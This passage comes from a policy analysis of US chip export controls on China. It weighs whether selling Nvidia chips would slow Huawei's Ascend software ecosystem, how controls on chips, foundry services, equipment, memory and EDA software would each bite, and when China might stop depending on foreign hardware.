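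Chinese laboratories could give Huawei the same help. Epoch AI thinks they may be more willing than closed American companies to share details of their models, since many already publish them and want a strong domestic supplier. Huawei has also committed tens of thousands of its own chips to outside developers.

If this is right, design could matter in the future even if it has little effect on output today. HiSilicon would learn from its customers which operations to speed up and which number formats to support. Its designs could therefore improve during years when a memory shortage kept output low, and the improvement would be worth more once memory became plentiful.

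A rough calculation suggests that selling China Nvidia chips to hold back Huawei's software could benefit Washington only if Huawei's output were large. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 with Chinese memory. If Ascend chips reach half of Nvidia's utilization in training, and experience with leading laboratories would close this gap, Chinese developers would gain useful computing power equal to 500,000 H100s. Selling them three million H200s to prevent this would give them six times as much. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, and the same improvement would add the equivalent of six to nine million H100s. The sale might then benefit Washington, provided that it held back Huawei's software for years.

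That condition is doubtful while Ascend chips are scarce. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so more Nvidia chips in China wouldn't leave Ascend chips idle. They would mainly affect who uses Ascend chips and for what. A laboratory with enough Nvidia chips can reserve its Ascend chips for running finished models, and Huawei then learns less about training. Moonshot, for example, rents computing power for training and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers now that its access to that computing power is at risk.

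Renting was a compromise for Washington because Chinese developers kept using CUDA without owning the chips, and American officials could cut off their access later. With the November rule, Washington gave up that influence over their software to reduce their computing power.

### What each control would achieve

The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2022 and 2023 controls as restricting China's ability to both buy and make chips. The December 2024 rules added memory, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarizes their aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

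How well each control serves those aims depends on what limits China. The table compares two simplified cases. In one, Chinese factories can make as many good chips as TSMC, but Chinese designs are worse than Nvidia's. In the other, the designs are as good as Nvidia's, but good dies and memory are scarce.

| Control on | If design were the main limit | If manufacturing were the main limit |
|---|---|---|
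| Finished chips | Large, immediate effect, because developers would have to use worse chips | Large, immediate effect, because Chinese factories couldn't replace the missing chips |
| Foundry services | Small effect, because Chinese factories could make the same designs | Large effect, because good designs would go to a worse factory or remain unmade |
| Equipment | Small effect until factories needed to expand or replace machines | Large but gradual effect, because factories could keep using the machines they had |
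| Memory | Small effect, because Chinese companies could supply it | Large effect once stocks ran out, until Chinese output caught up |
| EDA software | Large effect after a year or more, when worse or later designs reached the market | Small effect on chips already in production, with some harm to new masks and later designs |

Controls on finished chips work whether China is limited mainly by chip design or by manufacturing, so their success can't show which limit matters more. Controls on foundry services and design software (EDA) are more informative because their effects differ greatly between the two cases. Huawei recovered quickly by using TSMC dies obtained through Sophgo, and it has steadily released new chips without normal access to American design software. Both facts fit a manufacturing limit better than a design limit.

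If Washington lifted one control at a time, Huawei would gain more from HBM than from design software, according to estimates for 2026. Twice as much HBM would add about 490,000 H100-equivalents. Design software that made its chips 10 per cent faster would add fewer than 90,000, and only after engineers had finished a new design.

Access to TSMC could add more computing power without any extra memory. An Ascend 950 with two 800 mm² dies made on TSMC's N3P process would have about four times as many transistors as the present chip. If speed rose in proportion, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected for 2026 would provide about 1.6 million more H100-equivalents. This is an upper limit, because the larger chips would need more power and would often wait for data. HiSilicon would also need a year or longer to rework the layout, and might need foreign design software for the newer process.

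Lifting equipment controls for a single year would have almost no effect, because factories need time to install new machines and raise their yields. Lifting them for five years could matter more than lifting any of the other controls, since new lithography machines would let SMIC make denser logic dies and help it increase its output.

### How long dependence would last

Chinese companies could overcome a lack of design skill fairly quickly. Biren had a working chip within three years of its founding, and HiSilicon took two years to replace Cambricon's AI circuits with its own. If design were the only problem, Chinese companies might need two or three generations of chips to catch up, or roughly three to six years. Software could take longer, because Nvidia introduced CUDA more than a decade before Huawei released CANN, and users have been finding faults in CUDA since its introduction.

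China would stop depending on foreign manufacturing at different times for different parts. Its memory supply is likely to improve first, as CXMT expands its HBM output. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese companies to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC won't be able to exceed the transistor density of a 5 nm process before the end of the decade. Blablová and Rahman also expect China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

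A Chinese developer's reliance on Western hardware also depends on how powerful a chip it needs. Epoch AI expects the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to come close to that of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. A company satisfied with that speed could stop buying from Nvidia around 2029, if Huawei makes enough chips. A laboratory that wants to match the largest American training runs would still need Nvidia's newer chips or several times as many Huawei chips.
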